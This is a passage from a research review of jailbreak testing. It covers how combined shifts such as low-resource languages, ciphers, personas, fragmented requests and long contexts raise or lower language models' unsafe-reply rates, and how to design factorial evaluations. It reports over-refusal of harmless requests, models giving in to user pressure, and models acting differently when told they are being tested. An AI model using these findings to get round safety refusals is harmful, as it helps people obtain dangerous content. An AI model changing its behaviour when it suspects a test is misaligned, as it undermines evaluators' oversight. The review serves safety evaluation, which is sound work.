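| Atil and colleagues | Anti-refusal rules, nine languages | GPT-4o (2024), Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 200 | −12 to +63, +12 to +48 | Mixed, + | Unclear whether the rules were translated |
| Said and Sani | Hausa, temporal framing | GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 60 | −30 to +18 | Mixed, within noise | High baseline rates |
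| Fu and colleagues | Fragments, long context | 15 models, most from 2025 | 100 | −41 to +54 | Baseline is zero | Fragments may contain parts of the answer |
| Mondal and colleagues | Pretext or scene, four Indian languages | Three small open models (2024–25) | 300 | −49 to +4 | Mostly − | Partial answers count as safe |
| Bugnot and colleagues | 132 ordered pairs of rewrites | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, DeepSeek (older models) | Up to 520 | Unknown | Unknown | No rates for plain requests |
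| Zhou and colleagues | Language of instruction, language of content | Four models, tested October 2026 | 190 | −5 to +2 | Mostly − | Both shifts are translation |

The two most extreme contrasts, both for Welsh text in images, aren't the most reliable, because they come from models that understood almost none of those images. Of the experiments that give separate results for more than three models, only the one by Singhania and colleagues has an interaction of the same sign for every model. An interaction therefore seems to depend as much on the model as on the pair of shifts.

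### Ceilings and dominant shifts

A common explanation for sub-additive results is that one shift has already removed most refusals, so the other has few left to remove. This ceiling effect often accounts for only part of the shortfall. For Gemini 3 Flash, the additive expectation for fragments in a long context is 127%, so even a combined rate of 100% would have given a contrast of −27 points. The actual contrast was −41. For Llama 3.1 8B with a pretext in Punjabi, the ceiling accounts for only 6 points of the 40-point shortfall.

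Said and Sani attribute Gemini 3 Pro's small interactions to a "floor effect", meaning that so few replies were safe that combining shifts could hardly reduce safety further. But the additive expectation for the past tense in Hausa was 85%, well short of the limit, and the contrast for temporal displacement was +18 points.

If one shift dominates, the combined rate should equal the rate for the stronger shift alone. The contrast should then be the weaker shift's effect with its sign reversed. GPT-5.1's results for Hausa and the past tense fit this pattern well. Hausa alone added 32 points to the unsafe-response rate but added only 2 when the request was already in the past tense, for a contrast of −30. DeepSeek's results in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues also fit. It answered 10.0% of requests with only the content in Spanish and 8.9% with both parts in Spanish. In the tests by Bugnot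 and colleagues, fictional framing was so effective alone that adding another rewrite usually made it less effective.

In MultiJail, translation raised ChatGPT's rate almost as much with the role-play instruction as without it, so role-play fits less well than it first appears.

### Requests that lose their meaning

The models' failure to understand the prompts probably explains most of the negative contrasts for Welsh and Tamil images, and the fall in unsafe replies when Nguyen and colleagues stacked more ciphers. It may also have lowered the rates that Marx and Dunaiski found in isiXhosa and isiZulu conversations. Llama's partial answers in Punjabi suggest a related difficulty with writing a useful reply.

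It can't easily produce a positive contrast, though. GPT-oss-20b had a contrast of +45 points for fragments in a long context, and it pieced together every harmless request in the same format.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash understood each prompt by asking it to restate the instruction and the content. It restated both correctly for 70% of prompts. In the full sample, the model's refusal rate was about 5.3 percentage points higher when the instruction was in the foreign language than when the content was. Among requests that it understood in both forms, the difference was 4.6 points for Spanish and 6.0 for Chinese, so misunderstanding seems to explain little of the difference. They didn't repeat this check for the interactions.

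A negative contrast caused by poor comprehension could disappear or change sign in a more capable model with the same safety training.

One transformation can also erase the other before the prompt reaches the model. This requires a step that rewrites the whole prompt, so the explanation fits many of the pairs tested by Bugnot and colleagues. In MultiJail, machine translation may have partly erased the role-play instruction, which worked much less well in translation than in English.

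Erasure can't explain the results of Zhou and colleagues, who translated each phrase separately and put it back into the original English sentence, or those of Fu and colleagues, who placed the same fragments in longer texts.

### Extra caution

Two odd features together might make a model more likely to treat a request as harmful than either would alone. Claude Opus 4.5 gave its fewest unsafe replies to future-tense requests in Hausa, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 1% of color-cipher requests spread over several images, compared with the 33% expected if the effects were additive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused 69% of harmless requests in unusual image formats. Broomfield and colleagues suggest that ciphers are more common in safety training than in pretraining. If so, a model could learn to associate the format itself with harmful requests.

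Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*. They told four open models, including Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-32B, that the conversation was a safety test. The warning raised refusals of harmful requests by 10.6 points in English and 14.4 points in five Indian languages, and refusals of harmless requests by 1.1 and 4.5 points. The extra rise in Indian languages was almost the same for harmful requests (3.8 points) as for harmless ones (3.4 points), which looks more like general wariness than better recognition of harm.

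The 3.8 points may be an underestimate, because Gemma already refused more than 91% of harmful requests in Telugu and Kannada without the warning. But the experiment used an explicit warning, so it doesn't show that an odd format alone makes a model suspect a test.

Zhou and colleagues could test the explanation directly, because they ran 50 harmless requests through all nine of their combinations. But for these requests they only report comparisons between translating the instruction and translating the content.

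### Two pushes on one tendency

The contrast may differ in sign between models without any special mechanism. If a model has a single tendency to answer, measured in log-odds, and each shift moves it by a fixed amount, the sign of the contrast in percentage points would depend on the model's baseline, as in the worked example with low, middle and high baselines.

The best evidence that language models can behave this way comes from outside safety testing. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) placed irrelevant text before a question with two permitted answers. The text was a list of animals, a story with reworded sentences, the same story with typos, or a block of computer metadata. The questions were whether the model preferred 5 or 7, whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones, and whether the model was conscious.

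For each of 16 open models and each pairing of text and question, they sampled 12,000 random versions of the text and fitted an additive model:

log-odds of an answer = constant + one score for the choice made in each position

The model explained a median of about 75% of the variance in log-odds on new prompts, and between 54% and 93% in nine cases out of ten. Its predictions often also held for prompts built to have scores far outside the range of the random prompts.

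Small effects of this kind can add up to a large one. Boix-Adsera and Tessler raised Qwen3-8B's probability of answering yes to the moral question from 6% to 99.93% by rewording six sentences of an irrelevant story. That is a change of 10 in log-odds, or about 1.7 per sentence. One rewording with this average effect would raise the probability from 6% to 25%, and two would raise it to 64%. The contrast for those two would be +20 points, even with no interaction in log-odds.

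Boix-Adsera and Tessler also measured interactions directly, by giving each of ten positions two possible animals and testing every combination. In Qwen2.5-7B, the separate effects of the animals accounted for 87.3% of the variance, and interactions between pairs for another 9.5%.

It is unclear how far this additivity carries over to refusals. Most of the cues were weak, and almost any smooth curve looks nearly linear over a small range, though the success with extreme prompts suggests that this doesn't fully explain the fit. The fit also got worse when a list repeated the same animal, unlike the lists used to estimate the scores. Combined safety shifts may similarly take a model outside its usual range.

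The task matters too. A model choosing between 5 and 7 can interpret the question in every version and only has to give a one-word answer. To answer a harmful request, a model has to decode the request, fail to recognize the harm or fail to refuse, and write a useful answer. A cipher can affect any of these steps.

For reasoning models such as GPT-5.6, Boix-Adsera and Tessler also focused on questions with intermediate baseline probabilities, because estimating log-odds takes many more samples when the probability is near 0% or 100%. Well-trained models refuse harmful requests close to 100% of the time.

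Research on model internals gives mixed support for a single tendency. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 between an internal measure of refusal and the unsafe-response rate across personas in Llama-2-13B, a model from 2023. Such correlations would be expected if all personas acted through the same quantity, but the reported p-values imply only five data points.

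In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), artificially strengthening a compliant persona inside a Llama model suppressed most refusals. Removing the persona signal from the later layers brought the refusal rate back to 96.8%, close to the original 97.4%, while removing a random signal left it at 1.6%. If a strong persona can suppress refusals this much, a second shift would have few refusals left to remove, and the two effects need not add in log-odds.

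Log-odds may also be the wrong scale. In the many-shot experiments by Anil and colleagues, effects added in log L instead. The worked example for that scale has no interaction in log L but has a contrast of −3.0 in log-odds.

### Compounding, interference or additivity

Three results support the view that combinations generally compound. Singhania and colleagues found positive contrasts in all six models, in both points and log-odds. Claude Sonnet 4 became less safe under the anti-refusal rules in all nine other languages but not in English. All seven models that refused most fragmented requests became much less safe when the same fragments were scattered through a long text. The last two results are more relevant to strong models than the tests on weak ones, because they involve models that refuse most requests under either shift alone. However, repeated chances to fail explain about half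 of the excess in Japanese conversations, and the results with anti-refusal rules come from a single prompt.

The evidence for interference covers more combinations. In Mondal and colleagues' tables, the contrast is negative for 23 of 24 combinations. In Bugnot and colleagues' experiment, most of the pairs with enough surviving prompts did no better than the stronger of their two parts alone. ChatGPT's average contrast in MultiJail also became strongly negative when the role-play instruction was in the same language as the request. But nearly all of this evidence comes from small or old models and from automatic translation or rewriting, the conditions in which misunderstanding and erasure are most likely.

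Additivity in log-odds would explain why the interaction's sign changes with the baseline. It is also compatible with all nine contrasts from Said and Sani, GPT-4's encoding results, and the tests of ciphered replies over several turns, because none of these contrasts is more than two standard errors from zero in log-odds.

Most of the agreement with additivity comes from experiments too small to rule additivity out. Larger or clearer effects depart from it in both directions. ChatGPT's contrast was −2.9 in log-odds for role-play in low-resource languages, while GPT-4o's was +2.5 for anti-refusal rules in Bengali. For the color cipher in several images, the contrast was +0.9 (standard error 0.2) for Gemini 1.5 Flash and −1.5 (standard error 0.3) for GPT-4o. Sonnet 4's crossover between English and other languages can't be additive on any scale that keeps the order of the rates.

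When baselines differ, it is better to start by assuming that effects add in log-odds than in percentage points, but refusals don't always follow this pattern. The evidence also doesn't support a general rule that combined shifts compound or interfere with each other.

### Models that refuse nearly everything

Models with very low baseline rates should give a cleaner test, because their rates are far from the ceiling. Suppose a model answers 0.1% of plain harmful requests and 1% under either of two shifts alone. If the effects add in points, it will answer 1.9% when the shifts are combined. If they add in log-odds, it will answer about 9%. A joint mechanism that compounds the effects would raise the rate above 9%, and interference would keep it below 1.9%.

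An evaluator could easily tell 2% from 9%, but would find it much harder to tell additivity in log-odds from a joint mechanism, because that requires a precise estimate of the baseline rate. At a baseline rate of 0.1%, 10,000 plain requests would produce only about ten unsafe replies.

The October 2026 experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes close to these conditions. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-5.4-mini and Mistral Small 4, which answered 0% to 11% of the requests in plain English. The published rates give 16 contrasts, ranging from −5.3 to +2.0 points. Twelve are negative, two positive and two within 0.1 points of zero.

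GPT-5.4-mini answered none of the 760 prompts in which both parts were in another language. For the other three models, the combined rate averaged 13.4%, compared with an additive expectation of 15.0% and an expectation of 18.0% from adding log-odds. The observed rate is only about one standard error below the additive expectation. The log-odds figure is less certain because it relies on baselines of 4, 6 and 21 unsafe replies.

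Zhou and colleagues tested for the interaction directly in refusals, comparing the same requests across cells. Of eight such tests on Gemini and DeepSeek, one was significant after correction for multiple tests. With both parts in Spanish, DeepSeek refused 4.7 points more often than expected from adding the separate effects (95% interval 2.1 to 7.9). The interaction was sub-additive, because translating the second part removed fewer refusals than translating it alone would have.

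These results are evidence against compounding as a general rule for models with low baselines, but they are a weak test of it. Both shifts are translations into high-resource languages, so they may work similarly. Translating only the instruction into Spanish raised the unsafe-response rate by about half a percentage point in Gemini and Mistral, so there was almost no second effect to combine. The most informative case is Chinese in Mistral, where translating each part alone added about 8 points. The combined rate was 23.7%, compared with 27.4% if the effects were additive, with a standard error of nearly 6 points.

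A second crossed experiment included two models with low compliance rates. In December 2025, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (*The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, 2026) asked six systems to write messages justifying digital abuse. They varied the writer's relationship to the victim and the type of abuse, among other factors. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most requests, and neither showed a significant interaction in log-odds between relationship and type of abuse. But Claude answered only 3.4% of 1,600 prompts, or fewer than three for each combination of relationship and abuse, so the test could have missed a large interaction. Unlike translation or encoding, changing the relationship or type of abuse also changes what the user is asking for.

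Fu and colleagues tested fragmented requests, which also started from a baseline of zero but gave very different results. The largest positive contrasts came from models that refused most requests under each shift alone. Across the 15 models, the contrast correlates at −0.85 with the additive expectation, partly because calculating the contrast involves subtracting that expectation.

A low baseline therefore allows compounding but does not guarantee it. One possible reason for the difference is that fragments and long contexts both require more reasoning before the model can recognize the request as harmful, while a short sentence with two parts translated into Spanish or Chinese probably requires little. This explanation would fit the finding that GPT-oss-120b became much less vulnerable to long contexts at higher reasoning effort, but nobody has tested it by varying reasoning effort across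 several pairs of shifts. None of the combined-shift experiments covers a leading model released in the second half of 2026.

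## What one-axis-at-a-time testing misses and what can replace it

The sign of an interaction depends on both the shifts and the model, so evaluators can't correct one-axis-at-a-time results with a general rule and have to measure at least some combinations. Five shifts, each present or absent, give 32 combinations, but testing 16 of them is enough to estimate every pairwise interaction if interactions among three or more shifts are negligible. Detecting pairwise interactions of a given size this way takes only about a third more replies than detecting effects of that size with single-shift tests.

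### Effects at the baseline

An evaluator who varies one axis at a time measures each shift with every other axis at its baseline. For GPT-5.1 in Said and Sani's experiment, such a test would have shown that the past-tense framing adds 45 points to the unsafe-response rate in English, but not that it adds only 15 in Hausa. A factorial design gives both figures and their average, 30.

To predict the effect of a combination from single-shift tests, the evaluator has to assume that each shift has the same effect whether or not the other is present, and choose a scale for measuring that effect. The table uses both percentage points and log-odds for GPT-5.1 and for the ciphered-reply tests published by Broomfield and colleagues.

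| Combination | Observed | Predicted by adding points | Predicted by adding log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa and past tense, GPT-5.1 | 85.0% | 115.0% | 94.9% |
| Several turns and ciphered reply, understood requests only | 54.1% | 42.4% | 43.5% |

Adding log-odds instead of points cuts the first error from 30 points to 10. It hardly changes the second, which is about 12 points and could be chance. The single-shift results alone couldn't have shown that one prediction was too high and the other too low.

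Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured how much single tests miss in a different task, answering questions about photographs. They damaged the image in five ways and the typed question in five ways, each at four strengths, which gave 40 single conditions and 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions. Of the questions that one Qwen model answered correctly without damage and under all 40 single conditions, it got 29% wrong under at least one combination. For a second Qwen model, the figure was 26%.

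Fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests failed, so an average would have looked reassuring. With 400 tests per question, some failures could be due to chance, but when Wan and Wang reran the failed tests, about 90% failed again. Testing the strongest image damage with the strongest text damage missed some failures. Of the questions that also passed all 25 of those combinations, 14% and 11% failed under a milder one.

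### Two figures that don't establish synergy

Some papers report large gains from combining techniques without measuring the conditions that would show an interaction. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* reports that the success rate on gpt-oss-20b rose from 14.3% with individual methods to 71.4% with a combination, or from one to five of seven harm categories. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

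The paper states that each of the combination's three elements has limited effect alone, but it gives a result for only one of them and none for plain requests. One pair of elements succeeded in five categories, the same number as all three together, so the third element added nothing to that pair. The pair's result would be exactly additive if the member with no reported result alone would have succeeded in four categories by itself, and plain requests in none. Success rates over all 70 prompts, ten per category, would have been more informative than counts of categories.

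*AttackEval* (Wang, 2026) gives a success rate of 97.6% for a pair of prompt-injection techniques, which try to override an AI system's instructions. Wang calculated this figure instead of measuring it, using a formula that adds a "synergy bonus" of 4 to 14 points to the independent-routes expectation. The two techniques succeeded 76% and 44% of the time alone, which gives an expectation of 86.6%, and the bonus adds the other 11 points.

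The bonus also determines which pair ranks first. Without it, the pair that Wang ranks fourth would lead with 88.5%, and the 97.6% pair would be third. "Success" here means only that a prompt passed a simulated filter, so even the single rates don't show whether a model would have complied.

### Five axes in 6, 16 or 32 cells

Suppose an evaluator wants to test five shifts: Swahili, a persona, an encoding, several turns, and text in an image. Testing them one at a time takes six cells, one for the baseline and one for each shift. A full factorial design, which tests every combination, takes 2⁵ = 32.

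A half fraction uses 16 of the 32 cells. One way to choose them is to keep every cell with an even number of shifts, namely the baseline, the ten pairs and the five combinations of four. The evaluator can estimate 16 quantities from these 16 rates: an overall average, five single effects and ten pairwise interactions.

This works only if interactions among three or more shifts are negligible. If each shift is coded as +1 when present and −1 when absent, the product of the five codes is −1 in all 16 cells. The product for any two shifts is therefore always the opposite of the product for the other three, so the data can't separate the two-way interaction from the three-way one. If the estimated interaction between Swahili and the persona is +10 points, part of that could be a three-way interaction between encoding, turns and images.

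Whether three-way interactions are negligible depends on the scale. In the earlier worked example, each shift adds 2 to the log-odds, and two shifts have an interaction of +28 percentage points when the baseline rate is 1.8%. A third shift of the same size raises that baseline to 11.9%, where the interaction of the first two is zero in percentage points. The three-way interaction is therefore −28 points, although there is no interaction in log-odds. For this reason, it is safer to analyze a half fraction in log-odds, and to run all 32 cells if the conclusions have to be in percentage points.

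The half fraction contains no cell with a single shift, so readers can't see the effect of Swahili alone. Another plan with 16 cells measures the baseline, the five single shifts and the ten pairs. It gives every pairwise interaction contrast directly and needs no assumption about three-way interactions. But each contrast uses only four cells, so the evaluator needs about four times as many requests per cell to reach the same precision.

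### How many requests

Take a baseline rate of 10%, a rate of 20% for each of two shifts alone and 40% for both. The interaction contrast is +10 points. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the contrast has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. With independent results, the number of requests per cell is

n = 2.8² × (0.09 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.24) / 0.10² ≈ 510

where the terms in the first bracket are p(1 − p) for the four cells. So the evaluator needs about 500 requests per cell, or 2,000 replies in all. Halving the size of the interaction quadruples this, and an interaction of 20 points takes only about 130 requests per cell. Detecting a single shift's effect of 10 points at similar rates takes about 250.

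A test of five shifts can estimate all ten pairwise interactions from the same 2,000 replies, because each reply counts toward every interaction. For any two shifts in the half fraction, four cells have both, four have neither, four have only the first, and four have only the second. With 125 requests per cell, each group of four cells has 500 requests. The table compares the plans at rates near 20%.

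| Plan | Cells | Requests per cell | Replies | Interactions it can detect at 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One axis at a time | 6 | 250 | 1,500 | None |
| Baseline, single shifts and pairs | 16 | 500 | 8,000 | Each pair, with the other shifts absent |
| Half fraction | 16 | 125 | 2,000 | Each pair, averaged over the other shifts, if higher orders are negligible |
| Full factorial | 32 | 63 | 2,016 | Each pair, averaged over the other shifts |

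The figures for the half and full factorials are somewhat optimistic. Cells that combine three or four shifts may have much higher rates, and a ceiling on those rates can shrink or reverse the interaction. Averaging can also hide an interaction that is positive in some settings of the other shifts and negative in others. An evaluator who tests ten interactions should also correct for the number of tests, and the simplest correction raises the required sample size by about 70%.

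Using the same requests in every cell reduces the required number, by half if results for the same request have a correlation of 0.5 between cells. However, 125 requests repeated in 16 cells are still a sample of only 125, and an interaction may vary a good deal between requests about fraud and requests about weapons. Evaluators who want to generalize to new requests should therefore add requests before they add repeated replies, though the supply is limited (AdvBench has only 520).

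Five hundred requests per cell may also be too few to determine which scale fits. In log-odds, the contrast in the example is only +0.17, with a standard error of 0.24. The evaluator could therefore establish that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects in percentage points, but couldn't tell whether it also does so in log-odds.

### Covering every pair

Software testers face a similar problem with programs that have many settings. They often use a covering array, a small set of tests in which every combination of values for any two settings appears at least once. Stronger arrays cover every combination for three or more settings. For five shifts, a pairwise array needs six cells, the same number as testing one axis at a time.

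| Cell | Swahili | Persona | Encoding | Several turns | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | | | |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| 3 | | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| 4 | | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | | | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | | | Yes |

Several tools generate such arrays. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists four, and its definitions allow constraints that rule out invalid combinations.

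Running these six cells tests every pair of shifts together, which is strong coverage for ordinary software. *Better Safe Than Sorry!* (2023), a study of security settings, reports that pairwise testing can detect all faults caused by one or two parameters. But a language model may fail on only some requests. If a pair of shifts raises the unsafe-response rate from zero to 5%, a single request will show no failure 95% of the time, and it takes about 60 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

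A covering array also can't estimate interactions. If cell 2 has a high rate, the cause could be any one of its three shifts, any pair of them, or all three together. If it has a low rate, the encoding may have made the Swahili unreadable and hidden a dangerous combination of Swahili and the persona.

Pairwise arrays did poorly in Wan and Wang's test. They treated the kind and the strength of damage as separate settings, so 25 combinations were enough to cover every pair of settings. With that many combinations, the arrays found 53% and 57% of the vulnerable questions for the two Qwen models. Random choice found about 43%, and starting with the strongest damage found 65% and 68%. An order learned from the failures of the other three models found 80%.

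Evaluators could apply the same idea to refusals by first testing the combinations that made earlier models fail. This saves money only if someone has already run the earlier tests. Wan and Wang needed more than 300,000 model calls to build their record of test results from scratch.

### Pooling information between cells

With many cells and few requests in each, some rates will be high or low by luck. A multilevel model reduces this problem by estimating all the cells together. For refusals, it could take the form

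log-odds of an unsafe reply = baseline + effect of each shift + interaction of each pair + tendency of the request

and treat the interactions as draws from one distribution and the requests' tendencies as draws from another. Estimates that rest on little data then move toward the average.

The simplest version models only rates, without separate effects. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses such a model to reduce the noise from tasks with few questions. Suppose the average rate across cells is 10%, and the cells are similar enough that this average counts as much as 20 replies, 2 of them unsafe. The estimate for a cell with 4 unsafe replies out of 10 is then (4 + 2)/(10 + 20) = 20% instead of 40%. With 40 unsafe replies out of 100, the estimate would be 35%.

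A multilevel model usually improves accuracy across all the cells, but in a safety test the exceptional cell may be the one that matters. If one combination defeats refusals 40% of the time and the others don't, the multilevel model will underestimate that rate until the evaluator collects more replies. A multilevel estimate of 20% from ten replies is therefore a reason to test that cell further.

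Multilevel models can also estimate how much results vary across the whole population of possible prompts. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) does this by treating prompt templates as a sample, which suits evaluators with a small budget. Analysts can decide whether a statistical model needs interaction terms by checking how well it predicts unseen data with and without them. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) compares eight candidate models this way, and the best one includes interactions.

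In *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, An, Song and colleagues (2026) analyzed a full 32-cell factorial with a simpler regression that allowed for correlation between replies to the same question. They tested whether models give in to a user who suggests a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. One factor was whether the system's instructions favored accuracy or pleasing the user, and the other four were kinds of pressure from the user, such as insults or demands for obedience.

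In the three open Qwen3 models, none of the 12 interactions between instructions and pressure was significant for giving in, so the effects roughly added in log-odds. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, three of the four interactions were significantly negative, the largest with a contrast of −2.1. The Qwen3 models did show significant interactions for answering correctly, with contrasts as large as −1.3. Whether effects are close to additive can therefore depend on the outcome measured, even within the same model.

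An and colleagues estimated only four of the ten pairwise interactions. They left out the six between different kinds of pressure, although a full factorial contains the data to estimate them. Estimating those six would show whether the effect of two kinds of pressure together is worse than the sum of their separate effects.

### Searching for the worst combination

An attacker needs only one combination that works. An evaluator can imitate an attacker's search with an adaptive search, which runs a few requests on each of many combinations and then concentrates on those that look worst. If the search succeeds, the evaluator can claim that a combination with a high unsafe-response rate exists. A failed search doesn't establish that none exists, and neither result gives an interaction contrast unless the evaluator also tests the parts of the combination.

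The worst result in a search also tends to be higher than the true rate. If 100 cells all have a true rate of 10% and each gets 50 requests, the highest measured rate will typically be about 22%. Evaluators should therefore retest the cells with the highest rates on new requests and report only the retest results.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, ran a large search of this kind for FAR.AI, a research organization. They collected 67 techniques, which can form more than 100 million valid combinations. They drew 1,000 of these combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. In July 2026 they tested them on leading models, with requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

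The search had three stages. Each combination was first tried on eight requests in each of five areas of harm. If it succeeded on at least half the requests in one area, it was tried on 24 new requests in that area and again had to succeed on at least half. In the last stage it was tried on all 72 requests for the area, and it counted as a "universal jailbreak" if it succeeded on at least 75%. The second stage removes many combinations that passed the first by luck. The last stage is a less independent check, because its 72 requests include the 32 from the earlier stages.

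| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The two zeros are good evidence that these models are much harder to break than the other two, but weaker evidence that no such combination exists. Finding none in 1,000 random draws is compatible with a true share of up to about 0.3%, or 300,000 combinations out of 100 million. Timm and colleagues state that meeting their standard doesn't guarantee a secure model.

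The results also don't measure interactions. Timm and colleagues report each technique's "marginal lift", the success rate of the random combinations that include it minus the rate of those that don't. The lift averages over many settings of the other techniques, so it is more useful than a single-shift test for predicting what a technique adds in combination. But they report no lifts for pairs. The expert's combinations mostly used techniques with positive lifts, and might have succeeded because those effects add up.

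The 75% threshold is reasonable for finding reliable attacks, but it hides partial failures. If two shifts have no effect alone but together raise the rate to 40%, the search would normally discard them despite the large interaction. Timm and colleagues also allowed at most one transformation per prompt, such as an encoding or a translation, because models often can't read prompts that chain several. The leaderboard therefore doesn't cover combinations such as a low-resource language with a cipher.

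Even so, Timm and colleagues recommend that developers test techniques in combination as well as singly, including multiple turns, multiple languages, encodings and images. Their approach shows this is practical on current models.

### The case for testing one axis at a time

Statisticians have mostly opposed changing one factor at a time since Ronald Fisher argued against it in the 1920s. His main point was that factorial experiments are more efficient, because every observation helps to estimate every effect. Veronica Czitrom made a similar case to engineers in 1999. But both compared designs by the number of experimental runs, and in tests of language models the replies are often cheap. Each new cell may need a translator, a check by native speakers and a fresh test of the automated judge. In that case, six cells cost much less than 16, even with the same total number of replies.

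Single-shift tests also make diagnosis easier. If Swahili alone raises the unsafe-response rate, the developer can add Swahili examples to the safety training and test again. If a prompt that combines a persona, an encoding and an image gets an unsafe response, the developer needs more tests to find out what to fix.

Another argument is that interactions may be rare. In the study of 132 ordered pairs of rewrites, only 5% to 14% of the pairs kept both changes intact and did better than either part. Software engineers have reached a similar view from experience with bugs. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs found more than 90% of software failures. *A Review of Pair-wise Testing* (2016) cites a finding by NIST, the US standards agency, that no failure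 needs more than four to six conditions. This supports ignoring very complicated interactions, as a half fraction does, but it doesn't support ignoring interactions between two changes.

One-axis-at-a-time testing is easier to justify for small changes to ordinary prompts. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on six ordinary benchmarks under all 24 combinations of two wordings, two numbers of examples, three kinds of random noise and two settings for randomness in the output. About 70% of the single-factor tests found no significant effect, and the significant effects explained at most 0.5% of the variation in scores. When no single change has much effect, an evaluator may reasonably give combinations a low priority.

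But the published tests cover only each factor's separate effect, and the study excludes adversarial changes. Its averages also don't show changes in individual answers. On the easiest benchmark, where every model scored at least 95%, the answers to between 6% and 19% of the questions varied across combinations of factors.

In the 2000s, Daniel Frey and colleagues defended an adaptive form of one-factor-at-a-time testing for engineers who want to improve a design. The engineer changes one factor, keeps the change if it helps, and then changes the next. This can beat a fractional factorial when measurements are precise or interactions are strong, because each new change is tested alongside the changes that have already worked. Attackers often work in a similar way. An evaluator can use the method to look for a bad combination with few tests, but the result depends on the order of the changes,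 and the method doesn't estimate most interactions.

One-axis-at-a-time tests are a sensible first step, and they may be enough to track whether a new version of a model has become worse on a known axis. But they are a poor way to decide which axes to leave out of later tests. An evaluator of Claude Sonnet 4.5 who kept only the shifts that had an effect on their own would have dropped long context and missed how much it weakens refusals of fragmented requests.

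### What to report

Evaluators can help readers most by publishing the number of requests and unsafe replies in every cell, including the baseline and each shift alone, and ideally the result for each request, which allows paired standard errors. The counts take little space. Readers can't calculate the interaction for gpt-oss-20b or for the 132 pairs because the counts are missing.

Evaluators should also report a comprehension rate for each cell and record refusals, irrelevant answers and unreadable replies separately. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a factorial study of psychological effects in language models, reports unreadable replies for each cell and counts explicit refusals as a separate outcome. For refusal tests, human readers should also review a sample of replies from every cell.

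Harmless requests also belong in every cell, not only the combined one. Other control cells can separate the parts of a complicated shift. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) compares two ways of giving a model a persona. The model gave unsafe replies 17.3% of the time when the system's instructions described the persona and 5.9% of the time when example conversations conveyed it. A control with harmless examples and no persona scored 2.8%, slightly below the 3.3% for plain requests. The paper concludes that the examples themselves make the model more cautious, so the gap between the two methods doesn't come only from how strongly they convey the persona. If the effects add in percentage points, though, this extra caution explains only half a point of the 11.4-point gap.

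Evaluators should choose the scale and which interactions to examine before they see the results. They should report each contrast in both percentage points and log-odds, with an interval for each, and state whether the additive expectation exceeds 100%. A paper that reports "synergy" should state the rule used to identify it.

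## What it means to call two axes independent

Taxonomies of shifts often call their axes independent or orthogonal. That can mean at least four things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| An evaluator can vary the settings separately | Build every cell and check that changing one setting leaves the other as it was |
| The effects add | Estimate the interaction contrast on a stated scale, precisely enough to exclude any contrast that would matter |
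| Failures are unrelated | Count the requests that fail under each shift alone, and compare the overlap with chance |
| The mechanisms are separate | Repair the weakness to one shift and see whether the weakness to the other changes |

A factorial design requires only that the settings can be varied separately. The other three claims are about how a model responds, and any one of them can be true while the other two are false.

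### Settings that vary separately

Two settings can look separate even when one changes what the other means. Maple and colleagues tested an attack that teaches a model a letter-substitution code from examples and then sends the request in that code. They varied the number of examples and the number of letters the code leaves unchanged. When all 26 letters are unchanged, there is no code for the examples to teach, so their number means something different. On Mistral-7B, the attack succeeded most often in that condition, at 49% to 81%.

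Even when both settings keep their meaning, their effects may not be additive. Going from one example to two lowered the rate from 17% to zero when every letter was changed, but only from 81% to 80% when no letters were changed.

Two axes can also fail the test when a hidden third change accompanies one of them. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) compared plain requests with role-play prompts on four small open models. For three of the models, the plain requests came with a default system message that the role-play prompts lacked, so the comparison measured the combined effect of both changes. They held the system message fixed in a separate factorial experiment.

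### Effects that add

Anyone who claims that two effects are additive has to specify the scale. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that when two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one always varies with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both.

A claim that two axes are independent also has to state the settings of the other axes. Chowdhury and colleagues split role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario and a suffix of task instructions, and tested all eight combinations on 457 requests. The contrast between scenario and suffix was +35.0 points without the persona and −9.2 with it. Switching to log-odds doesn't remove the difference, since average rates for three of the models give about +1.3 and −0.2. However, about one in six labels was marked uncertain, and if those were all wrong in the same direction, either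 contrast could change sign.

### Failures on the same requests

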